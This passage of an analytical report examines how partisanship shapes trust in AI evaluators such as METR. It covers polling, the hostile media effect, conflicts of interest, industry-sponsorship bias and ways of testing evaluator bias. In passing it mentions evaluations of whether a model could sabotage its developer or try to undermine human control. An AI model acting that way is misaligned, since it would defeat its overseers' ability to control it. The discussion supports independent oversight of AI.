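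Voters have not agreed on which party to trust with AI either. On 15 September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, a Rasmussen poll gave the Democrats a significant advantage, even though Rasmussen leans Republican. The most informative result may be from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

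Politicians are sending voters mixed signals about AI. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders, a senator on the left, and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally on the far right, have both called for federal action. According to Bloomberg's story, many candidates from both parties ran against AI expansion in the midterm elections. On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump announced a voluntary agreement with AI executives that included third-party safety assessments. Republican voters who follow the president's lead could reasonably conclude either that he supports outside evaluation or that he opposes the people who want it.

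### Trust in particular evaluators

No pollster seems to have published a question that names METR, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nobody therefore knows how many Americans have heard of these organisations, or whether Democrats and Republicans see them differently.

The closest evidence comes from Navigator, which asked people whom they trust to regulate AI. Respondents could pick up to three answers from a list, and "independent experts" outside government and the AI industry came first with 48 per cent. A new federal agency got 33 per cent, while AI companies and an international organisation got 21 per cent each. This is encouraging for evaluators, but slightly more than half of respondents did not choose independent experts, even though they could pick three answers. The question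 was also about regulating, which METR does not do.

Which overseer people prefer for AI depends heavily on the options a poll offers, and they seem willing to approve of almost any whose description sounds fair. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28 per cent, narrowly ahead of state governments and Congress. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly supported a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test.

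That goodwill may not extend to a real organisation. METR's critics deny that it is independent. Joe Bak-Coleman could choose independent experts in Navigator's poll and still argue that METR's staff are too close to the companies to count. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of respondents did not trust the leaders of AI companies, which suggests how much trust an evaluator could lose by being associated with them.

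Trust in people can divide along party lines when opinion about a technology does not. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed American adults and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", but found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. If voters come to see evaluators as another group of scientists, trust in evaluators could divide by party too, even if the evaluators had done nothing to cause it.

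### Whether the parties moved apart after September 2026

A reliable answer would require the same pollster to ask both parties the same question before and after September, and no such comparison seems to exist for concern about AI or views on regulation. The existing polls give a mixed picture. They include YouGov (2026), which asked about the pace of AI at the start of the summer.

| Answer | Poll | Field dates (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
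|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov | May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | September | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| AI will have a negative impact | Annenberg | June–July | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg | February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
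| Government has done too little | Annenberg | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Supports stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos | October | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Wants more regulation | Navigator | October | 74% | 61% | 13 |

The partisan gap on the pace of AI seems to have grown from 5 points to about 25. The two polls asked similar questions, and the difference is too large for sampling error alone to explain. Yet opinion among the public as a whole barely changed. In February, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and in September AP-NORC put the figure at 64 per cent. Republicans may have become less worried as Trump dismissed the danger, while Democrats became more worried. But the pollsters used different samples, which could explain part of the change.

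The apparent widening of the partisan gap on AI's effects is less convincing. Annenberg let people say that the good and bad effects would be equal, and a third did. Nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose "good" or "bad", so even people with a slight leaning had to pick a side.

The partisan gap on regulation shows no sign of widening. It was 24 points early in the year, and no later poll shows a larger one. The gap fell slightly between Annenberg's two surveys, but the fall is within the margin of error, which is about 10 points for a change in the gap with samples of this size. Annenberg re-interviewed more than nine in ten of its respondents in the summer, and surveying the same panel a third time would be the quickest way to find out how the gap changed in September.

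### Who has a side in the dispute

The people who fought over METR that autumn meet the conditions for the hostile media effect. Officials such as Sacks and Michael and critics such as Gyges and Bass hold strong views, want incompatible things from AI policy and care a great deal about the outcome. So do the online camps that circulated or attacked Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. Nobody has surveyed these camps, so the evidence is their members' posts, and those who post most are probably more extreme than the rest. But those frequent posters are also the people most likely to read a METR report. An evaluator could therefore face strong accusations of bias from its readers while most of the country has no opinion of it.

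Most of the public does not meet the conditions yet, mainly because one of the two sides is so small. Only 8 per cent of AP-NORC's respondents thought AI was developing too slowly. A general sample of 1,000 people might include only about 80 committed accelerationists, people who want AI to develop faster, which is too few to repeat the Beirut study with METR reports. An experimenter would do better to recruit from organised groups, as Vallone and colleagues did with student associations.

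Many people are already alarmed about AI, and some hold their views strongly enough that they could see a reassuring assessment as slanted, even if there are few people on the other side to call it alarmist. This would resemble Republicans' one-sided distrust of fact-checkers more than the Beirut result. Feelings are strongest about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 44 per cent of adults strongly opposed having new ones nearby, up from 31 per cent in the spring. Opponents of a data centre may have no view on whether a model could sabotage its developer, so their anger may not extend to the organisations that test for that risk.

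If more people come to oppose putting AI safety first, they will most likely be Republicans who are now undecided about Trump's AI policy. Most of these Republicans put safety first for now, but if they come to see warnings about AI as attacks on the president, readers could start to split by party over a METR report.

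## Telling perceived bias from actual bias

That kind of split would not tell us whether METR's report was accurate. Perceived bias is what an audience believes about a source's slant, whereas actual bias is a systematic error in what the source reports. The hostile media effect is a finding about perceived bias. It means partisans would probably accuse METR of bias even if it were perfectly fair, but they might also accuse it if it weren't. Anger from both sides therefore doesn't show that METR is getting it about right, though people in its position are often tempted to think so.

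### Does criticism from both sides prove neutrality?

Suppose we have no idea whether a source is neutral or slanted, so we give each possibility a 50 per cent chance. Suppose also that both sides complain about a neutral source 80 per cent of the time and about a slanted one 60 per cent of the time. We then learn that both sides have complained. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

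P(neutral | both complain) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 57%

The complaints have raised our estimate of the chance of neutrality by only seven points. This is because the update depends only on the ratio of the two rates, and 0.8 / 0.6 is just 1.33. A sceptic who started at a 20 per cent chance of neutrality would end at 25 per cent.

Other assumptions about partisans give very different answers:

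| Assumption about partisans | Both complain if neutral | Both complain if slanted | Chance of neutrality, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They complain about most things | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| They rarely complain about a source that favours them | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Somebody on each side always complains | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| They complain mainly about real faults | 20% | 30% | 40% |

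The saying works well only if the camp that a slanted source favours doesn't complain. In the contrast model from earlier, with readers at +4 and −4 and a distortion of 0.3, both readers call a report hostile whenever its true position is between about −0.9 and +0.9. In the standards model, the range is −1.2 to +1.2. If these models are right, complaints from both sides would rule out a strong slant but not a mild one.

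METR's critics were self-selected, and in a large camp someone will object to almost any report. If a camp has 1,000 vocal members and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of attacking a report that favours their side, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. The existence of critics on both sides is therefore almost no evidence about whether METR is biased. The share of each camp that objects would be more informative, but nobody has measured it for METR.

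An organisation can also be alarmist in general but gentle with the companies, as Bass suspects of METR, and so deserve complaints from both sides. Suppose this third possibility is as likely at the start as the other two, and that both sides criticise such an organisation 95 per cent of the time. Criticism from both sides then raises the chance that the source is neutral from 33 per cent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.95), or 34 per cent.

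An evaluator midway between two camps can still be wrong. If one camp puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the other at 50 per cent, an evaluator who estimates 25 per cent will annoy both. If the true figure is 1 per cent, that estimate is too high by a factor of 25, and an accurate evaluator would have angered mainly the more worried camp. Whether complaints come from one side or both is therefore only weak evidence of whether an evaluator is biased.

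### What a complaint alleges

A complaint of bias is more useful when it includes a claim that others can check. Eagleman's description of METR as "far-left" mostly reflects Eagleman's feelings about it. Gyges, by contrast, quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Readers can check this whatever they think of Gyges or AI.

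A tie alone does not prove an error. A critic would also have to show that the tie could influence a conclusion, and then that it did. Bak-Coleman writes that the argument is about structure, not anyone's actions or intentions, so it suggests that bias is likely but does not show that METR got something wrong.

METR's own complaints about Anthropic are a good example of the more demanding kind of complaint. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR objected to how Anthropic used a staff survey, citing the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and earlier METR research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic could answer each of these points with evidence, and a reader could judge the answer without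 knowing METR's connections.

That review also counts against the charge that METR is too soft on Anthropic, as does METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator determined to please Anthropic would have left out the threshold. It would also be odd for an evaluator trying to frighten people to agree that the risk was low. Neither review is strong evidence, though, because a lenient evaluator might criticize a company's reasoning and still avoid any verdict that would cost the company money.

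### METR's money and conflict policy

METR says on its website that it is funded mainly by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

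METR does accept free use of the companies' models. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and METR calls its supply of free tokens "significant" and uses it for evaluations, research and engineering. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

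Free tokens are a smaller temptation than cash because nobody can spend them on themselves, but an evaluator that has built its research around them would not want to lose them. Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement more easily than the operational one, since it could not have done the November assessment without Anthropic's data, staff interviews and permission to enter.

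METR's rules on money are strict compared with those of Transluce and Apollo Research. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 it received 32 per cent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The policy permits payment from AI companies within limits, although Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. Apollo Research goes further in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in older industries.

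METR's policy on personal conflicts relies more on judgement. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Bak-Coleman quotes METR's test, which is to imagine publishing every detail of a staff member's potential conflict and how that person contributed, and then ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

This is a sensible question, but it is about perceived bias. Outsiders can lose trust in a report because of a tie that didn't affect what it says. If everyone on the team shares a belief, it can distort the report without worrying anyone. METR's staff also have to imagine the outsider, and naive realism could lead them to imagine someone who thinks as they do.

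*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. METR's mission statement warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Someone who joined METR because of that belief might read ambiguous evidence as alarming, even with no financial motive. This could have happened in the November assessment, where much of the important evidence was ambiguous. The belief may be correct, so holding it is not itself a bias, but rules about donations cannot prevent it from biasing how someone reads the evidence.

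### Objections to the Forum's standard

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, which Transluce dates to 4 December 2025. METR's staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Under AEF-1, evaluators fill in a checklist for each evaluation and must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman complains that the standard ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields while freely citing its own contributors.

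Bak-Coleman's second post opens with an invented case. A man who co-founded an AI company gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father, an investor in the company, funds the group through his charity. During an evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report. Bak-Coleman says that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts. The objections this story illustrates vary considerably in strength.

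Recent employment is the easiest to verify. The checklist question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor, so someone who resigned last week can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman says that a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report covering OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. He also names a former OpenAI consultant who later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of an OpenAI model.

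A pending job offer is a stronger temptation than a past job, because the company can still withdraw it. One evaluator on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the question on simultaneous employment, which was literally correct. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR did not hide them, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the most relevant conflict in the report.

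AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation to control the evaluator. It does not expressly forbid a rival to do so, and only requires disclosure of a rival's shareholding. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines: someone with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Bak-Coleman's example of a rival's stake is Goodfire, which became an outside assessor for OpenAI in November 2026 after Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If such a stake did cause a bias, it would presumably make the evaluator too harsh, while most critics of the evaluators fear they are too lenient.

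Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard has a "soft spot" for family, friends and colleagues. One such tie involves METR, which helped investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That addresses the concern about the board seat, but under a rule that covered prospective roles, it would also matter when discussions about the seat began.

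Evaluators' interest in future access may be the hardest conflict of interest to remove. The evaluator in Bak-Coleman's story worries that a critical report would mean no further invitations. Real evaluators have the same reason to worry. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access. This affects every evaluator a company invites in, including one with no friends or former colleagues there. A checklist of questions about individuals can't detect this conflict, and disclosing it would tell readers only what they could already guess.

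Bass objected to donors' holdings in September. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes how much money could be involved. Redwood Research, which OpenAI also brought in after the Hugging Face incident, depends on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned.

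Each step in Bass's argument, from a harsh verdict to a smaller grant, is possible, but the whole chain is a weaker influence than a job offer. It more plausibly shapes the field over many years, as groups whose work suits wealthy donors grow and others close.

### What METR and the Forum can say in reply

Neither METR nor the Forum seems to have published a point-by-point answer, so their position has to be inferred from what they and others have written elsewhere. After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved with the Forum sent him AEF-1, which became the subject of his second post.

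The main defence is that few people can do this work, and most of them know each other. AI companies and safety officials made that argument to Curi. METR's founder, Barnes, argues more specifically that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR needs people who follow frontier research closely and has to compete with the companies for them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper, argues that excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would probably be impractical and undesirable, so disclosing and managing conflicts in proportion to their seriousness matters more. Rotating evaluators would weaken personal ties, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

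These are good reasons not to ban former employees, but they do not make the ties harmless. A small labour market makes some ties more worrying, because the company under evaluation is also one of the few places where an evaluator could find a similar job at higher pay. The argument also doesn't cover every case, because replacing one person who is in job talks with the company is much easier than finding an entire team with no connections to the industry. Asking evaluators about their ties over the past four years, as PNAS does, would exclude nobody.

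The Forum's open letter does more than AEF-1 about future access, because it asks companies to protect evaluators against retaliation and to give several organisations access at once. Both measures would make it less risky for an evaluator to write an unflattering report, but companies remain free to decline them.

### Does the result depend on who pays?

An evaluator's incentives can make bias likely, but someone has to compare the evaluator's results with something else to find out whether it exists. Medical researchers have done this for decades because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products.

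Bak-Coleman links to the best-known summary, a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017) called *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. It combined 75 papers that compared studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies reported favourable results for the treatment 1.27 times as often as the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), so if 50 in every 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

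Part of this gap could be innocent, since companies may choose to test treatments that are likely to work. That explanation is less convincing for trials that compare two companies' drugs directly. Heres and colleagues (2006) collected such trials of newer antipsychotics and found that the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90 per cent of the industry-sponsored ones. They titled the paper *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, three results that cannot all be true.

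On most of the usual measures of quality, the sponsored studies in the Cochrane review were no worse than the others, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who received which treatment. But a sponsor can influence the results before a trial, by choosing a weak competing treatment or an unsuitable dose, or afterwards, by choosing what to publish. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the published record on antidepressants with the 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Research by professional, candid researchers can therefore still be biased when a company with a stake in the results controls what they study or what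 readers can see.

The size of the effect found in medical studies does not apply to METR, because those studies measured the influence of sponsors' money, and METR takes none from the companies. The two cases are similar in that the company controls information, since Anthropic decides what METR may see and redacts what it may publish. The Cochrane review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results, which suggests that readers should trust the data over the authors' summary. The redactions largely prevent readers of the November assessment from doing so.

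A similar study of AI would compare how evaluators with different ties rate the same model. Transluce's donors include many Anthropic employees and METR's may not, so one could check whether Transluce rates Anthropic's models, but not Google's, more favorably than METR does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers another comparison, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same process. But four companies are far too few to separate the effect of social ties from real differences in safety, whereas the medical researchers could draw on thousands of trials.

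### Hiding the company's name

Blind rescoring needs fewer evaluations. A researcher removes the developers' names from records of AI models at work and asks evaluators to score how dangerous the behaviour is. The same evaluators, or similar ones, then score the records with the names attached. A more informative version attaches a false name to half of the records, so that the same behaviour appears once as Anthropic's and once as OpenAI's. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz tested readers this way with the Fox and CNN logos, but here the subjects would be evaluators.

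Suppose evaluators score each record from 0 to 10, and the difference between the two scores for one record has a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 records, the standard error of the average difference is 2 / √100, or 0.2 points. If evaluators habitually scored Anthropic half a point too gently, the bias would then show up clearly.

Medicine again shows that such habits can have large effects. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) reviewed 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors rated the same kind of outcome, usually a partly subjective one. The unblinded assessors had access to the same patients and mostly had no reason to lie, but they exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36 per cent on average.

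The method is less suited to a whole safety assessment, because an evaluator who has spent eleven weeks at Anthropic knows whose data they are reading. It also detects only favouritism between companies, so it would miss an evaluator who finds every model too frightening, whether or not the names are shown.

### Checking forecasts against events

Forecasts are a better test of general alarmism, because they can be checked against events, whatever anyone thinks of the evaluator. If an evaluator makes 100 separate predictions of harm and gives each a 30 per cent chance, about 30 should come true. If only 15 do, the evaluator has been too pessimistic, and if 45 do, too relaxed. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large when the predictions are independent.

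The forecasts people care about most are the hardest to check. Suppose one evaluator gives each of 50 models a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is 61 per cent on the first evaluator's figures and 95 per cent on the second's. If none occurs, someone who had trusted the two equally should now be about 61 per cent confident that the second is right, which is far from settling the question even after 50 models.

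In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also notes that companies do not usually make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. So an evaluator can be wrong about such things for years without anyone being able to prove it.

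METR could still make more modest forecasts that would be informative, such as how many serious incidents companies will report next year or when a model will pass a particular test. Its estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before could also be checked later. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, so a figure well outside that range would count against the estimate.

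### Giving rivals the same evidence

That estimate also shows how much freedom an analyst has. METR based it partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An alarmist could have led with 2.9 and an apologist with 1.1. METR published the range, so readers can see the choice, but they still have to trust METR's reasons for preferring the middle.

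A rival evaluator that expects a different answer from METR's could test those reasons. It should commit to a method before seeing the data, or it too could choose a result it likes. METR is already repeating and extending one of its earlier experiments, on how much AI speeds up programmers. That can expose a fluke, but it would probably carry over any bias METR's staff share. If a group that thinks METR is alarmist and a group that thinks it is captive both arrived at a figure near 1.9, neither accusation would explain the result very well.

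For now, outsiders cannot attempt this with the full evidence. On 27 November, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to provide the unredacted report, for the commercial reasons the company had already given. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

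Anthropic could have METR's estimate replicated without publishing the material behind it. It could show the same material, under the same confidentiality, to an evaluator chosen by METR's critics, and let both publish their estimates. Anthropic has already taken on SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, but this tests METR for bias only if one of them answers the same question from the same evidence.

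## What perceived bias does to trust in an assessment

Until a rival evaluator can check METR's work in that way, readers have to decide for themselves how much weight to give it. Those who suspect a bias can still learn from METR by discounting the findings that a biased evaluator would have produced anyway and paying more attention to the rest.

### How a suspicious reader discounts a verdict

Suppose an evaluator calls every AI system "safe" or "unsafe". A trusting reader thinks the evaluator correctly labels 80 per cent of safe systems and 80 per cent of unsafe ones. The reader therefore expects an "unsafe" verdict to be four times as likely for an unsafe system (80 per cent) as for a safe one (20 per cent). By Bayes' theorem, an "unsafe" verdict multiplies the reader's odds that the system is unsafe by four, and a "safe" verdict divides them by four.

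A second reader thinks the evaluator is alarmist. This reader agrees that it would catch 80 per cent of unsafe systems, but expects it to call 60 per cent of safe ones "unsafe" as well. For this reader, an "unsafe" verdict multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by only 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. A "safe" verdict is stronger evidence, because the evaluator would give it to 40 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, which multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 0.4 / 0.2, or 2.

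A third reader thinks the evaluator is captured by the industry, and expects it to call 80 per cent of safe systems "safe" but also 60 per cent of unsafe ones. For this reader, "safe" shifts the odds by 1.33 and "unsafe" shifts them by 2. If all three readers start with a 20 per cent chance that the system is unsafe, they end up here:

| What the reader thinks of the evaluator | "Unsafe" shifts the odds by | Chance of unsafe afterwards | "Safe" shifts the odds by | Chance of unsafe afterwards |
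|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 4 | 50% | 4 | 6% |
| Alarmist | 1.33 | 25% | 2 | 11% |
| Captured | 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 16% |

Each verdict shifts all three readers' beliefs in the same direction, but it shifts the suspicious readers' beliefs much less. To become more than 90 per cent sure that the system is unsafe, the trusting reader needs three "unsafe" verdicts from evaluators who make their mistakes independently. The reader who suspects alarmism needs 13, and would probably deny that the verdicts were independent if the evaluators all knew each other. Someone who thinks, as Bass does, that METR cannot be trusted on anything may expect its verdicts to be unrelated to the facts, in which case no number of them would change that person's belief about the system.

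Both suspicious readers learn more from the verdict they did not expect, but in this example they still learn less from it than the trusting reader does. Whether they learn less depends on how often they think the evaluator would give that verdict by mistake. If the second reader believed that an alarmist evaluator would catch 95 per cent of unsafe systems, a "safe" verdict would multiply the odds that the system is safe by 0.4 / 0.05, or 8, which is twice the factor for the same verdict from an evaluator the reader trusted.

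A reader who correctly suspects the evaluator of bias is rational to discount the assessment this way. But if the second reader's suspicion is wrong, they have moved only from 20 to 25 per cent when the evidence justified moving to 50.

### Why people believe a mediator on their own side

The discussion so far has treated an evaluator like a thermometer that reads too high or too low, which leaves out that the people doing the evaluation know how readers will react and can choose their words accordingly. Kydd's *Which Side Are You On* (2003) analysed this problem for mediators in international disputes, using a game-theoretic model of "cheap talk", in which the mediator faces no penalty for lying.

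In the model, two countries are dividing something they both want. The first is content with its present share, and the second may or may not be willing to fight for more. A mediator with some information about the second country's willingness to fight advises the first, which then makes an offer. A larger offer lowers the chance of war.

In Kydd's example, the first country has 60 per cent of the prize, and the mediator's information is right 60 per cent of the time. Suppose that information indicates that the second country won't fight. If the mediator says so and the first country believes it, its best offer leaves it with 50 per cent, and the mediator puts the chance of war at 20 per cent. If the mediator lies and says that the second country will fight, the first country keeps about 42 per cent, and the chance of war falls to about 3 per cent. A neutral mediator who wants only peace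 will therefore always say that the other side is ready to fight. The first country can work this out, so it ignores the advice.

A mediator who also wants the first country to do well has a reason to be honest, because the lie would reduce that country's share. When such a mediator recommends a concession, the country can believe it. But the bias has to be moderate. With Kydd's figures, the mediator must value the first country's share between about 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as that country does. A mediator who cares less will lie to keep the peace, and one who cares more will hide a real danger to prevent a concession.

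Kydd illustrates this with two warnings. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, sent word to Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Argentina's leader didn't believe it. In 1999 Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Two cases are weak support for a general theory, especially as weeks of NATO bombing could also explain why Milošević gave in.

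In the dispute over AI, the concession would be to accept limits on development. People who want AI to move fast should find a warning most believable when it comes from someone who shares that goal and would have preferred to report that all was well. For the same reason, people who want AI slowed down should be most reassured by an evaluator who wants that too. Experiments on statements against interest, meaning statements that go against what the audience expects the speaker to want, test this idea more directly than diplomatic history can.

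The model also implies that a neutral evaluator who cares only about preventing a catastrophe is in the same position as a mediator who cares only about preventing war. Such an evaluator has a reason to issue a warning even when it is unjustified, because the warning makes people more careful either way. Supporters of fast development could therefore accept that METR takes no side on AI policy and still have a reason to doubt its warnings.

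However, Kydd's mediator gives advice once, without evidence, and loses nothing by lying. METR publishes its methods, expects to issue more reports and would lose much of its reputation if someone caught it exaggerating. Kydd's model leaves out these reasons for a neutral evaluator to be honest, although they are weaker when outsiders cannot see the evidence.

The discounting calculation is closer to an earlier model by Calvert (1985) than to Kydd's. Calvert's advisers have fixed tendencies, and advice that goes against a known tendency is informative because it is rare. In Kydd's model, mediators choose what to say, and a bias towards the listener gives them a motive to tell the truth. Both models predict that unwelcome news is most convincing from a source on the listener's own side. Kydd adds that such sources are hard to find, because someone close to one side often has little new information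 about the other. The AI equivalent would be someone whom supporters of fast development trust and who has seen the companies' confidential evidence of danger.

### How much people really discount

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured how suspicion of political bias affects persuasion, though with a chatbot instead of an evaluator. They had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

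Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 per cent. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between stronger and weaker partisans.

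The transcripts suggest a reason. People who saw the strongest warning typed more and argued more, whereas one would expect them to type less if they had just dismissed ChatGPT. This looks more like people defending their side than the calm discounting in the table.

A loss of 28 per cent is also much smaller than in the made-up example, where the reader who suspected alarmism moved 5 percentage points instead of 30. Some participants probably didn't believe the warning, and ChatGPT gave them arguments they could judge on their merits. Readers of a heavily redacted assessment see less of the reasoning, so they may rely more on their opinion of the evaluator and discount the assessment more heavily, though nobody has measured this.

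The closest experiment to an AI assessment concerns the spraying of antibiotics on citrus trees. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended the practice under both President Trump and President Biden, using the same scientific evidence. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, could therefore truthfully attribute the same arguments to either administration. They recruited 5,566 Democrats and told some that the arguments came from Trump's EPA and others that they came from Biden's.

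Participants who read about Biden's EPA were more likely to want spraying to remain legal (28.6 per cent) than those who read about Trump's (21.1 per cent). The Trump group also trusted the agency's scientific evaluation less. When the researchers let participants split a dollar between themselves and a non-partisan organisation that opposes the spraying, the Trump group gave away 39 cents on average and the Biden group 34. But in a separate survey three days later, the two groups were willing to pay about the same for orange juice.

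All the participants were Democrats, so this experiment cannot show whether Republicans would have reacted in the opposite way. It does show that a label can reduce both trust in a technical finding and support for the policy based on it, even when the evidence is the same. The orange juice result suggests that distrust may affect people's politics more than their habits. Someone who dismisses a safety assessment of Claude as propaganda might keep using Claude as before.

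### Corrective action and misjudged opinion

People who perceive a bias often try to counteract it. *When do we care about political neutrality* cites studies in which people who thought a news item was biased against their side sent emails or posted comments to correct it. Bass's call for Congress to investigate METR is the same kind of response on a larger scale. People may also turn to other sources. *Attacking the Gatekeepers* (Van Erkel and Soontjens, 2022) describes research in which people who thought the traditional media were slanted switched to alternative outlets, which were often more slanted.

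Perceived bias can also distort people's sense of public opinion, but this seems to happen mainly among those who are less involved. Christen and colleagues surveyed 122 students, as well as the managers and union members, about the UPS strike. Students who thought the article favoured the union tended to estimate that more Americans supported the strike, even after the researchers controlled for the students' own opinions. The correlation was weak, at 0.19.

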